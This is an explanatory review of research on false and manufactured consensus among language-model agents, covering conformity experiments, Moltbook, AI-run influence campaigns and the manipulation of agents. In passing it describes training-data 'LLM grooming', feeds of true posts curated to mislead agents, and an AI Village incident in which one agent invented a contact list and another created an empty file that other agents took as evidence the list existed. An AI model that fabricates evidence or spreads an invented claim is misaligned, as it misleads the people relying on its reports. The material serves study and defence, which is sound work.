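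Nearly all of these claims were false, so agents that affirmed them were wrong. To find out whether the agents favoured falsehood or affirmation, Fukushima rewrote the four claims as their negations. The groups affirmed the new versions too, and this time almost every agent ended up right. Groups also came to accept three true claims, even when only an eighth of the agents accepted them at the start. These groups evidently favoured affirming a claim, whether it was true or false.

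This could also account for some of the drift in Dhayalkar's experiment. Both myths in the simulations were affirmative statements, and Dhayalkar didn't test reversed versions. A simple check for any system of agents that discusses claims is to run it on a claim and its denial and see whether it accepts both.

This pattern doesn't hold for every model. Groups of a second model, Qwen3 8B, sometimes rejected a true claim that most of their agents had initially accepted. For this model, measurements of single agents predicted group behaviour well. On eight further claims, each tested at two message capacities, they correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the outcome would depend on how many agents were right at the start. Where it did, the predicted tipping point was off by an average of four percentage points.

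### Why the results differ

Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents rejected the Great Wall and brain myths after exchanging only percentages, but came to accept false climate claims after exchanging short arguments. These results count against the view that exchanging reasons leads groups to the truth and exchanging numbers alone leads them to error.

What the agents already knew is a better explanation. The two myths are widely known to be myths, and Llama's training data probably included many corrections of them. Fukushima instead chose climate claims on which the model was nearly undecided, so wording and peer pressure could decide the outcome. El and colleagues likewise kept only the questions on which agents' answers varied most. On the mathematics problems, the models still had some tendency to favour the right option, because the answer follows from the problem itself. A contested political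 statement has no answer that can be worked out this way, so the group's position depends on the model's leanings and habits. In El's experiment, one of these habits was unrelated to the content of the questions. The share of Llama agents choosing one of the two options fell from 39% to 16%, even though the questions were balanced so that each option was right half the time.

The studies also appear to disagree about networks, because they predict different things. Dhayalkar looks at a whole group's average confidence, in networks where every tie is alike, and concludes that it hardly matters how agents are connected. In the real groups of 12, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. El and colleagues predict which individual agents will switch opinions. Their predictions are much better when they know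 the connections, since it helps to know whose messages each agent reads and whether the tie is friendly.

The network connecting a group of agents can also occasionally determine the group's answer. On one question, El's communities kept their original answer in all four runs on a random network with some unfriendly ties, and changed it in all four runs on a grid where every tie was friendly. The researchers say this is uncommon. The entry point of a planted error made a large difference when all the work passed through a supervisor, but none of these networks had such a supervisor.

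### Conventions without individual bias

Agents can also agree on something without any evidence for it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents meet in random pairs and each choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own last five meetings and was not told in its prompt that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round.

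Some letters won far more often than others, although all were equally good. In some cases the agents preferred those letters from the start. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 70B agents showed no detectable preference in their first choices, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

Games with only two letters showed how this happens. In one, an agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, also without matching, chose Q only 45% of the time. The two figures would be equal if the agent treated the letters alike. This is still a bias of individual agents, but it appears only once they have a history, so testing an agent without one will miss it. Fukushima ran into a similar problem because leans measured with a bare question changed when the prompt also included a persona and a place for messages.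 An agent that seems neutral about a claim when asked directly may therefore still favour one side in a discussion.

After a group had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always played the other one. With enough of these agents, the whole group switched, and it took more of them to overturn a letter that the model favoured. In Dhayalkar's simulations, stubborn agents instead tended to prevent agreement. When up to 10% of the agents never moved from 95% confidence, the group's average shifted by at most 0.15, but the share of runs that reached a consensus often fell, from 100% to none for Llama. The incentives probably explain the difference, because only the agents in the letter game earned points for matching.

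### Tests on newer models

Most of these experiments used models that were small or already old. The largest in Dhayalkar's study has 9 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. Some evidence suggests that stronger models avoid particular faults. Fukushima gave the climate claims to a single Llama 3.3 agent with 70 billion parameters and found no sign that affirming messages had more influence (a ratio of 1.03, compared with 1.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model on the same claims). But the confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 1.64, so a moderate effect is still possible, and the study did not test groups of the larger model.

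El and colleagues tested one group of 64 agents on more recent models, half on GPT-5.6-sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On political statements, the pressure model predicted the GPT-5.6-sol agents' next answers with 84% accuracy, compared with 52% for a version that ignored the other agents, so these agents did respond to their neighbours. For this group, the researchers used a single network with one run per question. They report how well the pressure model predicted the agents' answers, but not whether the agents became more accurate or drifted in one direction.

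The agents in the three studies of opinions also had to answer immediately, with a single number, word or letter. Deployed agents can usually reason at length, search and run calculations, so they have less need to rely on others for anything they can work out themselves. That would help more with a mathematics problem than with a figure based on data they cannot see, as in the battery paper.

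## False consensus in groups of agents

False consensus is unplanned agreement that is wrong or much stronger than the evidence warrants. It can result from conformity or from an error that the agents shared before they communicated.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two routes in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government. On the structural route, agents with the same base model, training or prompts make the same mistake, so they never disagree. On the dynamic route, some agents start with a different answer but switch to the one the others seem to favour. Reid and colleagues use "false consensus" only for agreement on an incorrect conclusion. The wider definition used here also covers groups that happen to be right, because their agreement still makes the result look better tested than it is. For example, four reviewers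 might approve a sound battery paper that none of them checked.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report by the same group, gives a hypothetical example of each route. In one, a bank's fraud-detection system uses five agents, all adapted from one base model, to monitor transactions, look for patterns, score risk, check compliance and issue alerts. Fraudsters find wording that the base model always misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. No agent influenced another, so an auditor who read their messages would find nothing suspicious. In the other example, a panel of agents plans a product launch. One pushes for social-media campaigns, and the rest agree and neglect trade shows and business partnerships. Recording each agent's plan before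 the discussion would make the lost alternatives easy to see.

One way to tell the routes apart is to run the group again with the agents' messages hidden from one another. If the agents still agree, their agreement comes from something they have in common; otherwise, it depended on the discussion. Showing that the agreement is false also requires ground truth, because agents may each recognise an obvious answer or persuade each other with good arguments.

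Agents can also be misled by files that other agents leave behind. In the AI Village, a public experiment described by Reid and colleagues, agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude Sonnet agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and later agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error. Reid and colleagues class this as a separate kind of failure because the agents never voted or made a joint decision, but it fits the wider definition of false consensus.

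### Replaying 100 human discussions

The most informative experiment on both routes uses the Wason card task, a puzzle with four cards that each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. Players choose which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. If the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, the answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

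Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 recorded online discussions of this puzzle with an agent in place of each person. Each agent received that person's answer from before the discussion, an instruction to defend it, and a reminder of it at every turn. Shao added these constraints because models otherwise solve the puzzle far more often than people do. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, either in chat mode or in a reasoning mode that works through a problem before answering. A group reached full consensus if all its final answers were identical, whether right or wrong.

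For the human groups, the rate of full consensus depends heavily on how a researcher treats people who said nothing:

| How the final answers are counted | Groups counted | Human groups in full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded choice | 100 | 24.0% |
| Only the answers that members submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Only groups in which everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

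About a fifth of the human participants never posted. If three members of a group of four reach the same answer through discussion while the fourth stays silent, the fourth member's original choice stays on record. The group may then count as divided even if the silent member was convinced or had left. Agents almost never stayed silent (0.2%), and the experiment required each of them to give a final answer. Comparing the agents with the 24% figure would therefore treat human silence as disagreement.

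Of the 45 human groups in which everyone posted, 51.1% reached full consensus, compared with 85.2% of their agent replays in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao adopted this comparison after seeing the results, which is normally a reason for caution. However, the comparison based on submitted answers gives almost the same gaps (34.0 and 43.9 percentage points, against 34.1 and 44.4), and the one Shao registered in advance gives larger gaps. The result also held when discussions ran for a fixed length instead of stopping once the agents agreed.

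Some of the excess depends on the prompt. When Shao did not tell the agents to defend their assigned answers, 98.7% of the chat groups and all of the reasoning groups reached full consensus. Telling them to do so lowered these figures to 81.7% and 96.0%, but reminding them of their answers at every turn did not lower the figures further.

### How often unanimous groups were right

More agreement is not a fault if the agents agree on the truth. Shao's figures also make it possible to work out how often a unanimous group was right, which is what a reader of its verdict needs to know:

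| Groups | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Share of unanimous groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, last recorded choices | 11.0% | 13.0% | 46% |
| Chat mode, original puzzle | 54.0% | 32.0% | 63% |
| Reasoning mode, original puzzle | 84.0% | 12.0% | 88% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 36.7% | 43.3% | 46% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 24.7% | 74.0% | 25% |

On the original puzzle, unanimous groups of agents were more likely to be right than unanimous groups of people. But the Wason task is famous, and the models' training data probably includes many explanations of it. Shao therefore replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle while keeping the logic the same. The reasoning groups agreed slightly more often than before, but 74% of all the groups now agreed on a wrong answer, so unanimity was no longer a reliable sign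 that a reasoning group was right.

Shao notes that the reworded rule is less natural and that ordinary words bring their own associations. The agents may therefore have misread the rule in the same way rather than conformed to one another. This would still be false consensus, and a reader could not detect it from the final answers.

Shao also ran the original puzzle with the agents' messages hidden from one another. In chat mode, 31.0% of groups then reached full consensus, compared with 87.0% when agents could read the messages. Discussion roughly doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, from 26.3% to 55.0%, but it raised the share that agreed on a wrong one almost sevenfold, from 4.7% to 32.0%. Unanimity was therefore a weaker sign of a correct answer after discussion, when unanimous chat groups were right 63% of the time, compared with 85% without it.

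By contrast, 91.0% of the reasoning groups reached full consensus even with messages hidden, always on the right answer, although few of their agents had been assigned it at the start. The agents evidently abandoned their assigned answers and solved the puzzle again. Giving copies of one model different opinions to defend may therefore only make a panel look varied. When agents could read each other's messages, all the reasoning groups reached full consensus, but 11.7% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

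These results show both routes at work in the same model, but not which one led to the wrong answers on the reworded puzzle, because Shao hid messages only on the original. The tendency to agree may also depend on the type of question. In a small replay of classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents held on to their assigned opinions more than the students did and agreed less. That replay covered only five groups with 20 students in total, which is too few to support a finding about ethical questions but is a reason to test other types of question.

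With a second model, Qwen3-14B, 65.7% of groups reached full consensus on the original puzzle, 42.0% on the wrong answer and 23.7% on the right one. Its unanimous groups were therefore right only 36% of the time. Groups of both models often reached consensus, but that consensus was not equally reliable.

### Agents that hide their doubts

A group can also appear to accept a norm that most of its members privately reject, because each member believes that the others accept it and goes along in public. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether agents do the same in 100 scenarios of 20 agents each, on policies such as a ban on petrol-powered leaf blowers and a return to the office. The prompts gave 16 of the agents private reasons to oppose the policy and told the other four to support it.

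YS first asked each agent privately for its opinion and then ran two rounds of public discussion. The share of agents that expressed opposition in private but not in public ranged from 64% for GPT-4o-mini to 94% for Kimi-K2.7. Conformity did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

The main weakness is that the prompts encouraged agents to keep quiet about their objections. They told opponents that other people seemed to support the policy, and set them the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in". YS repeated the experiment without either cue, and the rates still ranged from 52% to 92%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 92% to 52%, so the cues had caused much of its conformity, but Kimi-K2.7's barely changed.

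YS concludes that the remaining conformity emerges from the interaction itself, but the scoring leaves room for doubt. It counts words from two lists, such as "harmful" and "reasonable", and treats a statement with no words from either list as conforming, so an opponent who only asked a question would count as hiding its view. Human raters who checked 100 GPT-4o-mini scenarios found more conformity than the word count did (70% against 58%), which suggests that the method does not exaggerate the rate for that model. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 79% to 89% when YS removed both cues, which is hard to explain if the score mainly measures a wish to fit in.

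YS also asked agents from three models to estimate privately what share of the group opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but the average estimate was 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. The Kimi figure is doubtful because YS also reports that only 0.1% of its agents gave an estimate below 50%, which would make an average of 42% impossible. The other two results suggest that agents took public statements too much at face value.

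After the discussion, a new message openly criticised the policy and asked whether anyone else felt the same. YS counted a cascade if public opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. This happened in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, in none with Kimi, and in at most 26% with each of the other models. GPT-4o's rate rose to 64% when the message hinted that several people shared the concern, but was only 25% when the message reported an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the policy. The poll was much stronger evidence of what the group thought, so agents weighing the evidence should have responded to it more.

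None of these policies is true or false, and the agents' private opinions came from their prompts, so the study is poor evidence of how often agents suppress doubts about facts. But it shows that a group can produce a transcript without objections even when most of its members would object if asked privately.

### Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, can post, comment and vote on any subject, whereas agents in laboratory studies discuss a question set by the researcher. If contact alone were enough to make agents agree, agreement should appear on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines roughly the first twelve days of the platform, which had about 2.6 million registered agents, though only 38,830 of them had written a post.

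Li and colleagues found little sign of growing agreement. The average content of a day's posts soon stopped changing, but individual posts remained very different from each other and did not form tighter clusters after the first few days. Agents seemed to have little effect on one another. Their next posts were no closer to their own most popular posts than expected by chance, and commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it.

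To look for consensus directly, the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations that pointed to real accounts or posts, which differed from each other. This shows the agents had no common view of who mattered on Moltbook, but the experiment did not test whether they agreed on any factual claim.

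The measures of influence are similarly limited because Li and colleagues compared posts by the similarity of their embeddings, which mostly reflects subject matter. A post that accepts the 12% battery figure and one that rejects it would have similar embeddings. The method would also miss an agent that adopted a false claim from another agent but kept writing about its usual subjects. The researchers also removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation, which made sense for studying conversation but excluded the most uniform material on the site.

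*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, helps to explain why agents had so little influence on each other. It covered 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. Of the agents that posted, 91.4% never commented in the threads under their own posts, and in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply. A classifier found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases. It found open conflict in only 0.01%, but this does not show that the agents agreed, because most comments did not engage with the post's claims.

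Other studies of the platform are consistent with this. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) found that emotional tone spread only weakly over time. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and found that activity and popularity follow many of the same statistical patterns as on human sites. These findings are compatible because a few posts can attract most of the attention without changing what other agents write.

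### Who was writing the posts

Moltbook is also an uncertain test of how agents behave on their own, because people could direct them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026), a separate study from the one by Li and colleagues, cites security researchers who found only about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million claimed agents. In its own data, four accounts had written 32% of all comments. It also cites an earlier analysis, which found that about a third of messages were copies of viral templates.

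Ning Li tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. Many agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An account that posts every four hours, give or take one hour, scores about 0.25. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as influenced by people. The rest were unclear.

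Six stories from Moltbook attracted wide attention, including ones about the agents' supposed religion and their claims to be conscious. Ning Li traced four of them to accounts that posted irregularly and none to a clearly autonomous account.

The timing test may misclassify autonomous agents. If an agent wakes every four hours without human help and randomly finds something worth posting on a quarter of its visits, its score would be √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87, so Ning Li's method would not class it as autonomous. It would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits to score below 0.5. Scores above 1 require bursts of activity, but software can produce those too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their study acted irregularly, but their typical gaps were under four minutes. One had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is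 too short for a person.

Ning Li's view that attentive owners ran the irregular accounts has some independent support. After a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to log their agents in again, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, well above their usual share. However, attentive owners might only have restarted the software sooner. People probably shaped much of the most famous content, but the evidence does not give a reliable count of the accounts they steered. Steering could make posts more varied if thousands of owners want different things, or create the appearance of agreement if one owner controls many accounts.

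### Why the platform and the laboratory differ

Moltbook lacked most of the conditions that produced the laboratory results, so it does not contradict them. Shao's agents all had to answer the same question, could read a short discussion of it, and had to commit to a final answer. Moltbook's agents had no common task and gained nothing by settling a question. Many of their comments appeared within a minute of the post and had little to do with it.

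Memory probably matters as well. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no memory between sessions. Li and colleagues say individual agents do have memory, but find no shared record of the community's past. A group can hardly settle on a view if its members don't know what others concluded last week. The AI Village had a shared record in its files, and a false belief lasted there for days.

An open platform may therefore protect agents from the dynamic route simply because they take little notice of each other, but this does not protect them from the structural route. Many of ten thousand Moltbook agents might give the same wrong answer to the reworded card puzzle without having read any comments. Better memory and more useful comments would make it easier to correct mistakes on the platform, but would also make conformity more likely.

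### When agreement should raise confidence

A direct way to estimate the reliability of a group's agreement is to give the group similar questions with known answers and count how often its unanimous verdicts are right. If they are right 63% of the time, as in Shao's chat groups, a reader should be about 63% confident in the next one, however sure the agents sound. The estimate holds only for questions of the same kind, since a change of wording alone lowered the reasoning groups' figure from 88% to 25%.

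The answers agents gave before any discussion are usually worth examining separately. If the agents already agreed, conformity cannot explain their agreement, but they may still share an error, and that risk depends on how many effective votes the panel has. If they disagreed at first, the final verdict is only as reliable as whatever changed their answers. An argument that a reader can check may justify the change, and in that case even one agent's argument is better evidence than many approvals.

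For the battery paper, agreement would be the strongest evidence if several agents had analysed the raw data separately and reached the 12% figure without having seen it. A misread column would then be unlikely, but the equipment that measured the batteries could still have been faulty.

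## Manufactured consensus

Manufactured consensus is apparent agreement that one actor deliberately arranges among many sources, while hiding its control from anyone counting them. The agreement in Shao's card-puzzle groups was not manufactured, because nobody planned it. If the company that makes the battery additive ran 40 accounts posing as unconnected engineers, and all of them praised the 12% result, the agreement would be manufactured.

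A company can manufacture consensus around a true claim. The 40 accounts may be right about the additive, but the company would have posted the same praise if the additive did nothing, so by Goldman's condition the accounts add no evidence. Manufacturing consensus also doesn't require AI, since governments and firms were secretly paying people to pose as ordinary commenters long before language models existed.

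Disclosure can take a case outside the definition. Suppose a firm runs 500 agents that all recommend its product, and each one states who runs it. A reader can then count them as one source. If a search agent drops these disclosures and reports that "500 accounts recommend this product", the reader is misled, but the consensus is manufactured only if the firm was relying on the disclosures being dropped.

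A campaign whose members all use the same chatbot is harder to classify. If 3,000 residents oppose the closure of a hospital and each asks ChatGPT to draft a letter, the letters will look like the work of one operator. The count of opponents is still accurate, but the letters contain far fewer than 3,000 independent arguments. The campaign becomes deceptive if an organiser recruits people with no opinion, or supplies the text and conceals its part. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher et al., 2026) discusses a mixed form called "cyborg" propaganda, in which real people select and repost AI-written material so that a centrally supported campaign looks spontaneous. Some of those people may be sincere, in which case the agreement is partly real and partly manufactured.

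### What agents change

Running a thousand convincing personas used to require human writers. Operators could save money by having every account repeat the same text, but platforms can detect this because unconnected people rarely post the same words at the same times. Agents could remove much of this trade-off. They can word a message differently for each persona, keep track of what the persona has already said, answer replies, and continue for months while dropping whatever attracts no response.

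One part of manufacturing consensus, writing the messages, is already cheap. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware wrote short political messages in the voices of assigned personas. They caution that these experiments do not establish the cost of a whole campaign, which also needs accounts, local knowledge and an audience.

Hundreds of personas that run on one model may also be less varied than they look, because one model's answers are more alike than different people's. A detector might be able to pick up this similarity, but nobody seems to have measured it in a real campaign.

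### The argument about malicious swarms

The best-known forecast is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 22 researchers that *Science* published in January 2026. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, share objectives but vary their tone and content, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

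A crowd's judgement is reliable when its members judge independently, but people often form opinions from what their peers seem to believe, more than from evidence. An operator could place fake personas in communities that rarely talk to each other, so that a claim appears to have support on both sides of a political divide. Members who mistook this for real agreement would then repeat the claim, adding some genuine support.

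The paper also predicts damage from people knowing that such swarms exist. A small calculation supports this. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a claim, and five sources that are each right 80% of the time all assert it. If the reader is certain that the sources are independent, confidence rises to 99.9%. If the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that one operator runs all five and would have made them assert the claim whether or not it was true, confidence rises only to 80%, the same as from a single honest source. Even a 1% suspicion lowers it from 99.9% to 97%. Suspicion has this effect because an operator would produce exactly this kind of agreement. People would also trust honest groups less when they agree, and a campaign could benefit from being exposed.

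Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call these harms conditional, and much of their paper is a forecast. Language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory experiments, and deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The paper contains no example of thousands of personas coordinating themselves, or of agents running millions of small tests to find the most effective wording.

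The more recent paper from October 2026, which has the same lead author, finds "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. It also describes four levels of AI use in these campaigns. At the first level, people use models to write content. At the second, they also use models to supply distinct personas, which they still direct. At the third, agents adapt and coordinate with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to be the more immediate problem.

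### Documented operations

Most of the detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, because operators who use ChatGPT leave a record of their requests. In an operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review" (Connecticut Public, 2025), Chinese operators posted comments in English, Chinese and Urdu on several platforms. They often manufactured consensus on a small scale by generating both a post and the replies to it.

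OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two further campaigns of likely Chinese origin. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. An operator in the tariffs campaign called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) reports a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists.

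| Campaign | Main uses of ChatGPT | Observed reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres (likely China) | Comments and images | No meaningful spread beyond its own activity |
| Tariffs (likely China) | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| Latin America (Russia) | Reports to superiors, fake leaked documents, audio scripts | Fact-checks, official denials and a response from a member of the European Parliament |
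| Invented journalists (Iran) | Polishing articles, pitches to editors, batches of comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; comments drew little attention |

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in the Iranian case the operators ran seven fake journalists who pitched articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran. Someone who read several of these articles in different outlets would have counted several writers and several editors, although one operation was behind all the writers. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the operators' social media comments attracted relatively few likes, views or replies.

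The figure of nearly 100 articles slightly overstates how many editors the operation fooled. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), one persona posted in the community section of the US site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without prior review. But the UK-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

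The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. They also ran a fake research centre whose local staff apparently worked in good faith. OpenAI judged that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. An earlier, cruder Russian operation promoted a supposed community of international experts. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles under the experts' names had been copied from elsewhere online.

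None of these operations was a swarm as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues use the term. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes perhaps the closest step towards one, in which operators asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, though people still directed the work.

The record is biased because OpenAI can see only the operators who use its models and reports only those it catches. It cannot see an operator who runs an open-weight model on private machines. Failed campaigns may therefore be overrepresented among the known ones. Leaked documents give a partial view of what else exists. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes internal files suggesting that the Chinese company GoLaxy was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

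### Scarce reach

Sceptics mainly argue that it is hard to get people to read the posts. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that employed people to pose as Americans, ran a large operation on Twitter. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite this result but attribute the operation's limits to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI could remove.

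The documented operations suggest that labour was not the main limit on their reach. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI increases the volume of content and improves translation but does not solve the problem of distribution. Two years later, the Iranian operators could produce comments in bulk but still had few readers, while their articles reached the audiences of existing outlets. AI helped them get published there. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish.

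A similar pattern appears among agents. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) found that ten agents wrote 24% of the political propaganda on Moltbook, but that the comments under such posts were mostly neutral.

A manufactured consensus may also fail to persuade the people it reaches. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, volunteers compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer, and they repeated that answer about 37% of the time. One actor alone had almost no effect. Two produced errors on 14% of answers and three on 32%, but larger groups added little. When one other person answered correctly, volunteers made only about a quarter as many errors. If the same holds online, the thousandth persona adds almost no influence, and one visible dissenter greatly reduces the effect of the rest. But Asch's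 volunteers could see the lines for themselves, so they had better evidence than most readers of political claims do.

In a field experiment reported in *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) added a single fake upvote to randomly chosen comments on a news-discussion site. The next viewer was 32% more likely to upvote the comment, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. The experiment measured votes, not beliefs, so it shows that fake upvotes attract real ones, but not that they change what anyone thinks about the subject.

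Conversation may be more persuasive than the appearance that many people agree. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, the odds of agreement were over 80% higher than with a human debater. If the human debater had a 50% chance of winning someone's agreement, GPT-4 would have about a 64% chance. But the participants had agreed to debate, while a persona on social media must first get someone to talk to it. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence public opinion at all as an open question.

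### Consultations and reviews

People who submit fake comments don't need followers when the recipient is obliged to read them. A government agency that invites public comments, for example, often has a legal duty to accept and process all of them.

The largest known case of manufactured consensus was produced without language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and one college student produced 7.7 million against it. Many of these comments were identical or followed a template, which made them easier to detect.

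In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model far weaker than current ones to write 1,001 comments for a federal consultation about Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew the machine-written comments.

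*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) explains why the problem could grow without any fraud. The effort of writing used to limit comments to a number officials could read. Once writing takes almost no effort, everyone who wants attention has a reason to submit more, and the extra submissions compete for the same few readers. The agency can use AI to sort them, but the system's errors then determine whose views get heard. In the paper's real-world example, which again involves people rather than AI, activists sent local election offices so many requests for records after the 2020 US election that staff had to set aside other work.

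They do not report a measured case in which AI-written comments overwhelmed an agency. US agencies are also supposed to respond to the arguments in comments rather than count them as votes, which limits the harm a large number of comments can do. In a related dispute about opinion surveys, Westwood argued in 2025 that AI-generated answers threaten survey research, while *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) questions the evidence that such contamination is real and substantial.

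Product reviews provide better evidence that manufactured agreement can change behaviour. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews through private Facebook groups. Ratings rose briefly, and the manipulation had a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that many buyers had been misled. Humans rather than AI agents wrote these reviews. Shoppers are also receptive to this method because they are looking for other people's opinions and usually have no strong view of their own.

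### Agents as the audience

An agent that reads social media on someone's behalf may also retrieve a post that nobody has liked, and its summary can reach people who would never have seen the original. Grok can already search posts on X and describe what is happening there, and Reddit's AI search condenses discussions into answers.

Some operators already appear to write for machines. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues infer that its main audience is the software that collects text for training language models, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". This is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the tactic works. Research by Waight and colleagues (2026), cited by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, comes closer to showing an effect. It found Chinese state-coordinated media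 in training data, and further training on such material made open-weight models more favourable towards China's leaders and institutions.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hostile actor can mislead agents without stating anything false. They used 1,090 Twitter rumours from six events, including the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings air crash. For each rumour, agents read a feed of true posts selected to make it seem plausible without establishing it. Each agent first reported what it thought had happened, without knowing which rumour was being tested, and then judged whether the feed supported the rumour.

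Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Proprietary models averaged 74.4% and open-weight models 70.3%. In one case, the posts mentioned a police officer's presence early in the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. The agent concluded that he was the first victim, though none of the posts established this.

Asking more agents did not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues ran each model five times on the same feed, and the majority of runs accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. They also gave the feed and the five reports to another model to judge, which accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

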